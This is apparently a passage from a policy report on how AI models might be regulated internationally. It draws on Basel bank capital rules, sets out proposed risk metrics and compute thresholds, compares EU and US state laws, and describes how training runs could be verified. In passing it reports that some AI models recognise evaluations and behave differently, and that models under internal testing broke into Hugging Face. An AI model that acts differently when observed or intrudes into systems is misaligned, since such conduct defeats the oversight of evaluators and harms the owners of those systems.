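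Members then check one another's rules. Between 2012 and 2016, teams drawn from the membership compared every member's risk-based capital rules with the agreed text and published grades, and many jurisdictions amended their rules during a review. In 2014 the reviewers found the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because it had exempted banks from some of the capital required for derivatives. The EU kept the exemption. Peer review seems to work well when a government does not mind closing a gap, but poorly when it created the gap on purpose.

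A second weakness is that members may delay adopting rules while they wait for each other. Christie's *Basel Under Siege* describes how, in 2025, European banks asked the EU to go slowly on the last Basel III rules, which the Committee had finished eight years earlier. They feared that American deregulation would put them at a disadvantage, while American banks asked for relief so that European rivals would not outcompete them. Britain had already postponed one major element of the rules.

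The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009, has a wider task. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from most large economies, looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole and recommends responses. It too relies on peer review and national law, and it does not examine banks itself. Every year it lists the roughly thirty banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators then require those banks to hold more capital.

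### Canada's technology stability board

Canada has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which its prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. In an interview in September 2026, Carney said that a technology stability board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September and said that the board would evaluate models before their release.

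Solomon's version would go further than the FSB by testing models itself, which requires evaluators, secure computers and access to unreleased products. The FSB needs only reports from regulators who already have access to the banks. If the Canadian board copied the FSB closely, it would leave testing to national institutes and compare their findings.

By November Carney had described a more modest minimum. After raising the subject with Xi Jinping, he said countries should at least develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents (NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*). The Canadian government's summary of that meeting included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). On 3 December, days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon told reporters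 that something had to be set up "very quickly". Global News (2026) reported that he did not directly answer when they asked whether the board would definitely be created.

The G20 gave the FSB its mandate, but it is unlikely to sponsor an AI board at present. In September all its members, Canada included, backed American-led principles that favour existing sector regulators over new AI regulators (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*). Canada could start with a smaller group, as the founders of the Basel Committee did.

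### Safety buffers for frontier models

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts Basel III into a detailed scheme for AI. Financial regulators call rules "macro-prudential" when they protect the whole system rather than a single firm. The scheme covers models that developers run inside their own companies, for research or for writing code. Developers usually use their most capable models internally first, and most laws apply only once a product reaches the public.

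One half of the scheme deals with warnings. Laboratory staff, outside testers and independent researchers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a group of specialists in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, who would already have a plan for responding. It would also look for patterns that no single company can see. For example, if the same trick for defeating safeguards worked on models from two laboratories, the clearinghouse would alert the other laboratories.

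The other half sets "buffers". In this scheme a buffer consists of restrictions and extra testing, not money. Three metrics determine its size.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it behaved in ways its developer did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. "Effective" usually means adjusted for improvements in training methods, though Mehta does not say how to make this adjustment. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it can affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry at the time.

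Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical Model X, a research agent used by about 400 employees of a leading laboratory. Its training compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its autonomy is 0.70 because it has many tools and a lasting memory but is not allowed to release code by itself. Its reach is only 0.15 because the agent is internal, but this is above the minimum because other systems use code that it writes. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25.

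The regulator would base the buffer on the top of each factor's range instead of that figure. Because the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, the range for autonomy extends to 0.85 and the range for reach to 0.25. These values give a result of about 6.4 × 10^25, above the 5 × 10^25 at which the strictest tier begins. With full disclosure, Model X might have stayed below that threshold. Using the top of the range is probably the most useful idea in the scheme, because it gives companies a reason to disclose information that a regulator cannot force them to reveal.

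Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. Each tester's hours are multiplied by a weight for independence and a weight for access to the model:

CRTH = the sum of (hours × independence × access) over all testers

The laboratory's team spent 1,200 hours on Model X with full access, but its independence weight is only 0.3, so it contributes 360 weighted hours. An outside contractor worked 400 hours, with weights of 0.7 for both independence and access, and contributes 196. A government institute spent 80 hours and contributes 32, because it was fully independent but could only send the model questions, which has an access weight of 0.4. The 1,680 hours of testing therefore count as 588, well short of the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires.

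The weights give the laboratory a reason to grant the government institute fuller access. The laboratory's own team would have to work almost 1,400 more hours to make up the missing 412 weighted hours. The institute could do it in 1,030 hours at its present level of access, or in 412 with full access.

The third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Testers give it hostile prompts and long tasks from a standing set and record whether it keeps refusing what it should refuse and uses its tools with restraint. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

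Model X is in the top tier and fails both tests, so its developer must cut most of the model's outgoing connections and stop it from writing code for other systems until an independent audit. The developer also may not give it more users or tools before then. The thresholds and weights in this example are illustrative, and nobody has yet tried the scheme on a real model.

#### The Capability Surge Index

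Mehta's counterpart to the countercyclical buffer would tighten requirements for the whole industry when a Capability Surge Index shows capabilities advancing unusually fast. The index's main component is the recent growth of combined ECAR at laboratories that regulators designate as systemically important, a category modelled on the FSB's list of banks. It also includes two faster signals: models crossing a pre-announced capability threshold, and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. Mehta gives no formula for combining these components. As with the credit-to-GDP gap, officials would have to respond publicly to the index but would not be bound by it. They would measure growth over weeks or a few quarters because AI changes much faster than lending.

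ECAR measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader. Mehta regards this as an advantage because the scale moves with the frontier, but it also means that a model's score can fall without the model becoming any safer. If a rival released an agent twice as autonomous as today's leader, the top of Model X's autonomy range would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43, its ECAR would fall to about 3.2 × 10^25, and it would leave the strictest tier. If all the laboratories doubled their agents' autonomy together, every score would stay the same, and the main component of the surge index would not register the change, though the two faster signals could. A fixed scale for autonomy and reach would avoid this, but someone would have to extend it whenever a model passed the top.

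Relaxing the buffer is also harder to justify than in banking. A bank uses its released capital to absorb losses during a downturn. A slowdown in AI progress creates no such losses, and the models already in use remain as capable as before. Mehta's argument for relaxing the buffer is mainly political: rules that visibly loosen in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten. That may be true, but it supports dropping the restrictions added during a surge, not the basic ones.

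### Chatwell's capital reserve

Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposes a scheme closer to the bank rules. Laboratories would hold actual money in reserve against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against the intentions of its developers and users. The reserve would be a percentage of what a laboratory earns from selling tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models.

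His illustrative scale has three tiers. A specialised model whose outputs mostly come with a mathematical proof of correctness would require a reserve of 1 to 3 per cent of token revenue. A general frontier model that has passed standard evaluations and outside testing would require 5 to 10 per cent. A highly capable model that acts autonomously and whose reasoning nobody can verify would require 20 to 35 per cent or more. On token revenue of $10 billion, a laboratory in the lowest tier would reserve between $100 million and $300 million, and one in the highest at least $2 billion.

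Chatwell wants to change incentives before anything goes wrong. Safety researchers at AI companies are partly paid in company shares, so they profit from the growth they are supposed to restrain. He compares them with risk managers at banks before 2008. If a company had to set aside a third of the revenue from an opaque model, investors would value the company less, and its managers would have a financial reason to pay for safety research. He thinks fines would work less well because a company would not set money aside for them in advance, and he doubts that insurers could find anyone willing to take on the risk.

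One objection to using bank capital rules as a model is that banks hold capital because they can lose the money they lend, whereas AI laboratories do not lend and the worst fears about AI are not financial. Chatwell accepts that the non-financial harms matter more, but argues that the financial side is tangible and within policymakers' control, and may be their only means of putting pressure on the laboratories.

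Chatwell's use of token revenue as the base raises another difficulty, because a model earns none if the company uses it only internally or gives it away. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a reserve based on their sales would have been zero. Mehta's scheme would cover those models. Proof is also a narrow test of quality. It can show that a program meets a specification, but most answers from a general model have no specification to meet. Chatwell acknowledges that proofs would have to be combined with other kinds of testing, which brings back the problem of measuring risk.

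### Does the analogy hold?

#### Measuring the risk

A bank can check its estimates of default risk against actual defaults. If it estimates that each of a thousand borrowers has a 1 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, about ten should default. Even with such records, banks' risk estimates for identical loans differed widely. Participants in the OECD's meeting noted that AI has few past incidents to learn from. Mehta concedes that an auditor cannot check capability on a balance sheet, and that no market continually reprices a laboratory's risk as investors reprice a bank's.

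A regulator who sees an ECAR of 6.4 × 10^25 may be falsely reassured and forget that two of the three factors behind it are matters of opinion. Mehta raises this objection and replies that the metrics are meant to be tested and corrected in pilot exercises, and that a documented estimate can at least be challenged. Basel I offers some support, since its weights were also round numbers chosen by a committee, and they made banks easier to compare. But the committee had decades of evidence that mortgages default less often than company loans. Multiplying the factors assumes that doubling a model's reach does as much harm as doubling its compute, and nobody has comparable evidence for that. For now the metrics look good enough to decide which models to examine first, but too weak to justify an exact requirement.

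#### Absorbing the harm

A bank's capital shrinks automatically when a borrower defaults, because the bank bears the loss. If an AI agent damages a hospital's records, however, the hospital bears the loss, and the developer's capital shrinks only if a law or a court makes the developer pay. Chatwell's reserve would therefore need liability rules before it could compensate anyone. With those rules, it could cover a moderate harm, such as the cost of restoring computer systems. No reserve could undo an epidemic, and a sum large enough to cover one would exceed the value of any company.

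Besides their own capital, banks can rely on loans from a central bank in a panic. Mehta notes that nothing similar exists for a dangerous model that has spread, and concludes that the precautions taken beforehand matter more. This favours restrictions and testing over financial reserves as buffers. Restrictions and testing are less like bank capital, since nobody can draw on them after an accident, but they can prevent one. A regime could also use both types of buffer, with restrictions for catastrophic risks and a financial reserve for ordinary damage.

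#### Finding supervisors

The Basel Committee began with central banks and supervisors that already had legal powers over banks, and it set standards for how to use those powers. Few governments have supervisors with comparable powers over AI. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, told G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that many countries have no systems for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

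The gap is most serious in the United States, home to most of the leading laboratories. Mehta would give the clearinghouse to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the technical work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. Neither has the power to demand reports of AI incidents, as Mehta acknowledges, and the government has shifted the Center's focus from safety towards promoting innovation. The scheme would therefore start as a voluntary pilot that a later law could adopt. The European Union's AI Act already requires evaluations and incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models.

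Starting with volunteers is reasonable, but the first results would come from the companies with the least to hide. Strong supervisors also create a risk. Mehta warns that a government could use the reporting system to spy on laboratories or punish those out of favour. Mehta proposes limits on how the data is used, court review, and an expiry date for the system unless legislators renew it.

#### Gaming the metric

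Firms can game a metric that costs them money, so Mehta borrows remedies from Basel III. Assessors would use standard tables to assign autonomy and reach, much as Basel III's output floor relies on standard weights. Laboratories would publish their own scores beside the standard ones so that outsiders could see any gap, and auditors could penalise false reports. Because the metrics are averages over time, a company would gain little by looking safe on a single day.

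Researchers have found that some AI models recognise when they are being evaluated and perform differently, a problem that examiners do not face when they assess a bank's loans. A developer can also train a model on tasks like those in the standing set, which would raise its robustness score without making it more reliable on other tasks. Fresh and secret tests would help more with this second problem than with the first.

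Basel III responded to banks' sophisticated risk models by requiring a crude measure, the leverage ratio, alongside the refined one. Mehta partly follows this approach by setting a minimum value for reach, so that a powerful model in an isolated system does not score zero. Autonomy has no such minimum, however, so a low autonomy rating can still pull down the whole product. A closer equivalent of the leverage ratio would require a basic set of tests for every model above a given amount of training compute, whatever its other scores. Developers would find it much harder to argue down a compute figure than an autonomy rating, though the threshold could become outdated, like any compute threshold.

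## Choosing what the threshold measures

Mehta's formula multiplies compute, autonomy and reach, but most laws and treaty proposals use something simpler. The five main candidates are training compute, demonstrated capability, estimated risk, the developer's size or spending, and reach (how many people use the model). They differ most in how early they can be determined and in whether someone other than the developer can check them.

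| Measure | When it can be known | Who can check it | What it misses | Cost of applying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Cloud companies and auditors with chip records | Small but dangerous models | Low |
| Demonstrated capability | After training, with forecasts before | Testers with access to the model | Abilities that the tests do not bring out | High, because it takes specialists and time |
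| Estimated risk | After capability tests | Experts, who can check the reasoning but not the result | Harms that nobody thought of | Highest |
| Developer's size or spending | Before training, from past accounts | Financial auditors and tax authorities | New or small developers, government laboratories | Lowest |
| Reach | After release | Auditors with the developer's user records | Models in internal use, a few malicious users | Low, unless anyone can download the model |

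A regulator who wants precautions in place before training begins can therefore use only compute or the developer's finances. The other three measures become available later but are better indicators of the harm a model might do.

### Training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

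training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 63% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. Two models in the Llama 3 family, which the US company Meta released in 2024, have roughly these parameter and token counts.

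The rule works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate, based on the 37 billion, is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An inspector who knew only the total number of parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

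A second method multiplies chips, running time and speed, as in Heim and Koessler's A100 example, but uses the speed the chips reached in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a small model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. This method suits distrustful states better because it does not require knowing the model's design. Where both methods are possible, a large gap between their results is a reason to ask questions.

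#### What counts towards the total

The guidelines tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training text generated by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

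Developers may leave out compute for safety tests, failed experiments whose results they discard, and research that only added to their staff's knowledge. They may also leave out compute for generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain, training auxiliary models that score answers, and training any larger model whose outputs they used to train the new one.

These rules can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses the 405-billion-parameter model to generate some of its training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8.1 × 10^11 for the larger model. If the developer keeps 460 billion tokens and discards nine times as many, the larger model has generated 4.6 trillion tokens, using about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Adding the 6.3 × 10^24 from training the smaller model brings the total to just over 10^25. The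 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model do not count, although the smaller model benefits from them.

A cloud company's records cannot settle such a case, because they show how long the chips ran but not whether the chips were generating training text, which counts, or running safety tests, which do not. The Commission also accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

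Developers should make the estimate before the main training run. If it exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines do not bind developers. The Commission can amend or withdraw them, so a company close to the threshold should check whether a later edition has replaced the July 2025 text. The threshold in the Act itself is still 10^25, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text that includes the amendments of July 2026.

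American states count differently. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version one chamber sent to the other, includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, so the smaller model in the example might total 6.3 × 10^24 under the Illinois definition and 10^25 under the EU's. Agreeing on a number therefore achieves very little unless negotiators also agree on how to count.

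### Demonstrated capability

The main advantage of a capability threshold over a compute threshold is that it can cover a cheap specialised model as well as a huge general one. Its main disadvantage is that by the time testers discover that a model can help someone build a weapon, the model exists and a thief could copy it. Developers can partly address this by training smaller versions first and projecting how the full model will perform. The Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence when a developer argues that its model is not among the most advanced.

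Describing a capability precisely enough for a law is difficult. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban the release of "superintelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July had already shown that they could get into secured systems. Any model that writes code accelerates AI research to some extent, so without a stated degree of acceleration and an agreed test for it, a court could read that criterion as covering ordinary coding assistants or nothing yet built.

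Illinois leaves the drafting problem to the companies. Its law requires large developers to define their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, explain how they assess them, and publish the result. The people who know the models best can therefore revise the definitions, but two companies can set different thresholds for the same danger. An international body could write one definition and one test for each danger.

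A capability test can also correct a compute threshold that includes or excludes the wrong models. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose, a category with lighter duties, if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech meets both criteria, but the guidelines exclude it because it can do just one thing. A model below 10^23 can still qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

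The Commission considered whether it could define general-purpose models by capability alone and concluded that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible. It also wanted a test that small developers could apply easily. Expense is a weaker objection to testing the most powerful models, since a company that can pay to train one can pay to test it. The shortage of testers is a more serious problem. According to the guidelines, outside evaluation is still a developing field, and evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. Capability results also go out of date quickly, because users can give a released model new tools.

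### Estimated risk

Compute and capability matter to a regulator only because they are signs of possible harm. A risk threshold instead sets how much harm, at what probability, is too much. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue for this approach in their 2024 paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In one of their examples, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

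Their main argument is that risk thresholds are more principled. A company that refuses to release a model because it could help make a biological weapon, but releases one that could write a fraudulent email, has already judged how much harm each would probably do. A risk threshold makes that judgement explicit, so others can dispute it. It also puts different dangers on a common scale, so a government can compare a cyberattack with an epidemic and focus on where the expected harm is greatest. Fixing the level in advance makes it harder for managers to talk themselves into an exception shortly before a launch.

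Even so, the three do not want companies to base release decisions mainly on risk estimates yet, because the estimates are too unreliable. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to derive capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it.

An invented example shows how the derivation works and where it fails. Suppose a government will accept an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per year of a biological attack that kills a thousand people. Analysts believe that ten groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The existing risk is then 10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10,000 a year. A model that doubled every group's chance would add another 1 in 10,000, the most the government will accept. The capability threshold should therefore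 be set at the ability to double a group's chance of success.

But nobody knows how many groups there are. If there is one, a model could multiply that group's chance by eleven before reaching the limit. If there are a hundred, improving each group's chance by 10 per cent is already too much. The same risk threshold can support a very lax capability threshold or a very strict one, depending on a guess about the number of groups. Two rival governments could each choose the guess that suits them.

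Critics of risk thresholds contrast AI with nuclear power and aviation. Engineers know how often a given type of pump or valve fails, and can combine those rates to estimate the risk for a whole plant. The US nuclear regulator compares such estimates with a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. AI developers have no comparable failure rates. Many of the harms they worry about also depend on people who will change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

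Some participants in the OECD's meeting pointed out that the nuclear industry did not start with good numbers either. The first full study of accident risk in American commercial reactors appeared in 1975. A review panel later found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a loss of coolant and operator errors. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of danger while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Regulators should have paid more attention to its ranking of the dangers, even though its probabilities were a poor basis for a legal limit.

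Risk estimates for AI can probably help in the same way to decide which capabilities to test and which safeguards to pay for first. A treaty that depended on a precise probability would be unworkable at present.

Legislators already use a looser kind of risk threshold. California, New York and Illinois count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause property damage above $1 billion. Their laws define severity precisely but require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", which leaves companies and courts to settle the hardest question, how likely the harm must be. Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Such wording can work if one official has the authority to interpret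 it, but several governments would find it much harder to agree on what "imminent" means during an incident.

### The developer's size or spending

Financial measures are the easiest to apply, because large companies already keep audited accounts. The three state laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

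Revenue is a poor guide to what a developer can build, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's revenue grew from nothing to about $100 million during 2023. A revenue test of $500 million would have missed the company in 2024, when it released Claude 3, which investors had funded and which was then among the most capable models in the world. The test would also miss government laboratories, which may have no revenue. Illinois's law does not cover them because it defines a developer as a person or a nongovernmental body, but an international regime could hardly leave them out.

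A threshold based on spending would cover a start-up that runs on investors' money. New York's legislature at first combined its compute threshold with a $100 million training-cost threshold, but the final law follows California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so a developer could have passed the compute threshold and stayed below the cost threshold. The cost of a single run is also easy to understate. DeepSeek put the chip rental for V3's training at less than $6 million, which left out earlier research and experiments. A company's total yearly spending on AI research is harder to understate by leaving things out, although auditors in different countries would still need a common definition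 of AI research.

#### Entity-based regulation

A law can use a developer's finances to decide whether to regulate the whole company, as well as which models to cover. Entity-based regulation places duties on the company that extend to everything it does with advanced AI, rather than to one model at a time. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They suggest that the trigger could be the amount a company spends on AI research and development, and they point to finance and insurance, where regulators have long supervised whole firms. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to a later Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026).

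One argument for the approach is that many dangers come from how a company behaves. Weak security can let a thief take any of its models, and staff who fear dismissal will not report problems with any of them. The incidents of summer 2026 fit this argument because they happened during OpenAI's internal tests. A duty on the company to run its tests safely would have applied from the start, whereas a law that took effect only when a model was released would have applied too late.

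It is also often unclear where one model ends and the next begins, because developers merge models, shrink them and train one on another's outputs. The Commission found the boundary so hard to draw that its guidelines treat everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A regulator who supervises the company does not have to decide whether each new version is a new model, or revise a compute threshold whenever a more efficient training method appears. However, inflation and growth will eventually make a spending threshold outdated too.

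Small developers and universities would face no duties under this approach. This exemption is politically attractive, but it is also the approach's most serious weakness. A company with forty employees could adapt a powerful model that another firm had published, remove its safeguards and release the result without approaching the spending threshold. Or developers might split a project between independent firms that each stayed below the threshold. The approach could also burden large companies with pointless paperwork for harmless products unless the law limited the duties to their advanced work.

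Combining the two approaches addresses the worst of these problems. Regulators can supervise the large developers as companies and keep a compute or capability threshold for anyone else who builds a dangerous model. The state laws already do some of this. They cover a company once it trains a model above 10^26 operations, but if the company is also large enough, it has duties about its internal governance, its security and its own use of its models. Illinois requires a summary of the risks from internal use every three months by default. A bill in Congress may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models largely without people (recursive self-improvement). Those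 duties would depend on what a company was doing, whatever the size of the model it used.

### Reach

Some harms grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one person in a thousand, it harms a thousand people when it has a million users and a hundred thousand when it has a hundred million. For harms like this, reach is a better measure than compute, and the EU's threshold of 45 million users for online platforms is a precedent. Reach is also one of several criteria the Commission can use under the AI Act to place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the strictest category. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

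Reach is a poor measure of the risk of rare, catastrophic harm. A single user is enough for a biological attack, and the models that broke into Hugging Face had no public users at the time. Reach also can't be measured until a model is released, so it can't justify any precaution before then.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can easily count its direct users, but many other people use the model through other companies' products and don't appear in its records. If the developer publishes the model for download, nobody knows how many copies are running. One customer may also operate thousands of AI agents at once. An international regime could reasonably use reach to decide which released models need incident reporting in many languages or a contact point in each member state, but it should not use reach to decide which models need testing for weapons capabilities.

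### Thresholds in law in December 2026

All four main laws on frontier AI use training compute to determine which models they cover, and the three American ones also use revenue.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, steps to reduce risk, incident reports, cybersecurity | None | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
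| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency report and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Same | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Same | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

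The state laws are deliberately similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three laws, calls them a de facto national standard. They also apply to foreign developers, since they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

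The EU's lower threshold covers more models, including the 405-billion-parameter model, which at 3.8 × 10^25 is below the American thresholds. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 when Illinois adopted its law in July 2026.

Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 is defensible partly because it creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that holds unless the regulated party disproves it. A developer above the threshold can present test results to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, because it regards them as part of what the law requires of a powerful model. Exemption therefore depends on capability, whereas under a true risk threshold good safeguards could take a model out of scope. The Commission's choice is sensible,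 since a developer exempted for promising safeguards would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them. The American definitions offer no comparable way to contest the threshold, but this is easier to defend because their threshold is higher, at 10^26, and the duties are lighter.

The US federal government has no such threshold in statute. According to Mondaq, an order by President Trump set up voluntary oversight of "frontier models" but let the director of the National Security Agency decide the amount of compute. A second order, of 29 September 2026, told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and began work on a new legal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term means the same as the old one in existing law. The existing definition contains no threshold and is broad enough to cover a spam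 filter.

The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a replacement, but the order does not require the White House to publish it. No proposal appears to have been published by early December. On 29 November, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported only that Trump wanted the financial markets regulator to make companies use the term. Any compute or capability threshold in the proposal will have no legal force unless Congress adopts it.

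## Checking that a threshold has been crossed, and acting on it

A threshold has no effect until someone establishes that a model has reached it and someone else does what the rules then require. This takes five steps, which need different people and different kinds of access.

| Step | Who could do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a planned training run | The developer, through its national regulator | An estimate of the compute, with the place and dates |
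| Check the declaration | Cloud companies, national regulators, a joint secretariat | Chip inventories, usage records, power data, sometimes a visit |
| Test the model | National AI institutes, outside evaluators | The model itself and the computing power to run it |
| Decide that the model has crossed the threshold | A regulator or a body of states | The records or test results, and authority to rule on them |
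| Respond | Developers and governments | Legal power over the model or the chips |

Some domestic laws already cover part of this sequence. Under California's SB 53, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can verify their claims. The same steps are harder between countries, because neither government has authority over the other's developers.

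### Declaring a run

In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, Mark Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on covered chips. A declared and monitored run could go ahead at any size, but an undeclared run above the threshold would be a breach. Neither country would accept a cap on what its models can do, but each would get a warning of what the other was building.

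National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat could ask for access to a site.

Daley assumes that both governments want such a warning. They might, if each expects the other to keep developing AI and neither believes that a small lead will last. If a lead in AI could bring permanent dominance, the country in front would have little reason to join. The agreement would also need help from other countries that host chips. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites the White House as saying that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its leading model on Nvidia chips in Thailand,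 which it used through cloud services. A duty that applied only to data centres in the United States and China would not have covered that training run.

### Checking the declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the checking into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers used their chips as declared, and they have to rule out undeclared uses by accounting for the work of every known AI data centre and looking for unknown ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so these checks would miss smaller ones.

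It describes six sources of evidence. Security features inside the chips could log their activity, devices attached to the network could intercept data exchanged between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each could reveal a breach on its own, so a government would not have to trust any single one.

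Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, although their value depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal they are. The technical methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until researchers make substantial progress, and the Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. The institute says governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

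Inspectors need to be more accurate in larger data centres. A data centre with 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day and reach 10^26 in about 59 days. If inspectors could account for nine-tenths of its work, the unexplained tenth would take more than a year and a half to reach 10^26, which would leave time to investigate. In a data centre ten times as large, the unexplained tenth would reach 10^26 in about 59 days. If a treaty allowed a fixed percentage of error, inspectors would therefore have less time to investigate as data centres grew.

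### Why better checks expose more secrets

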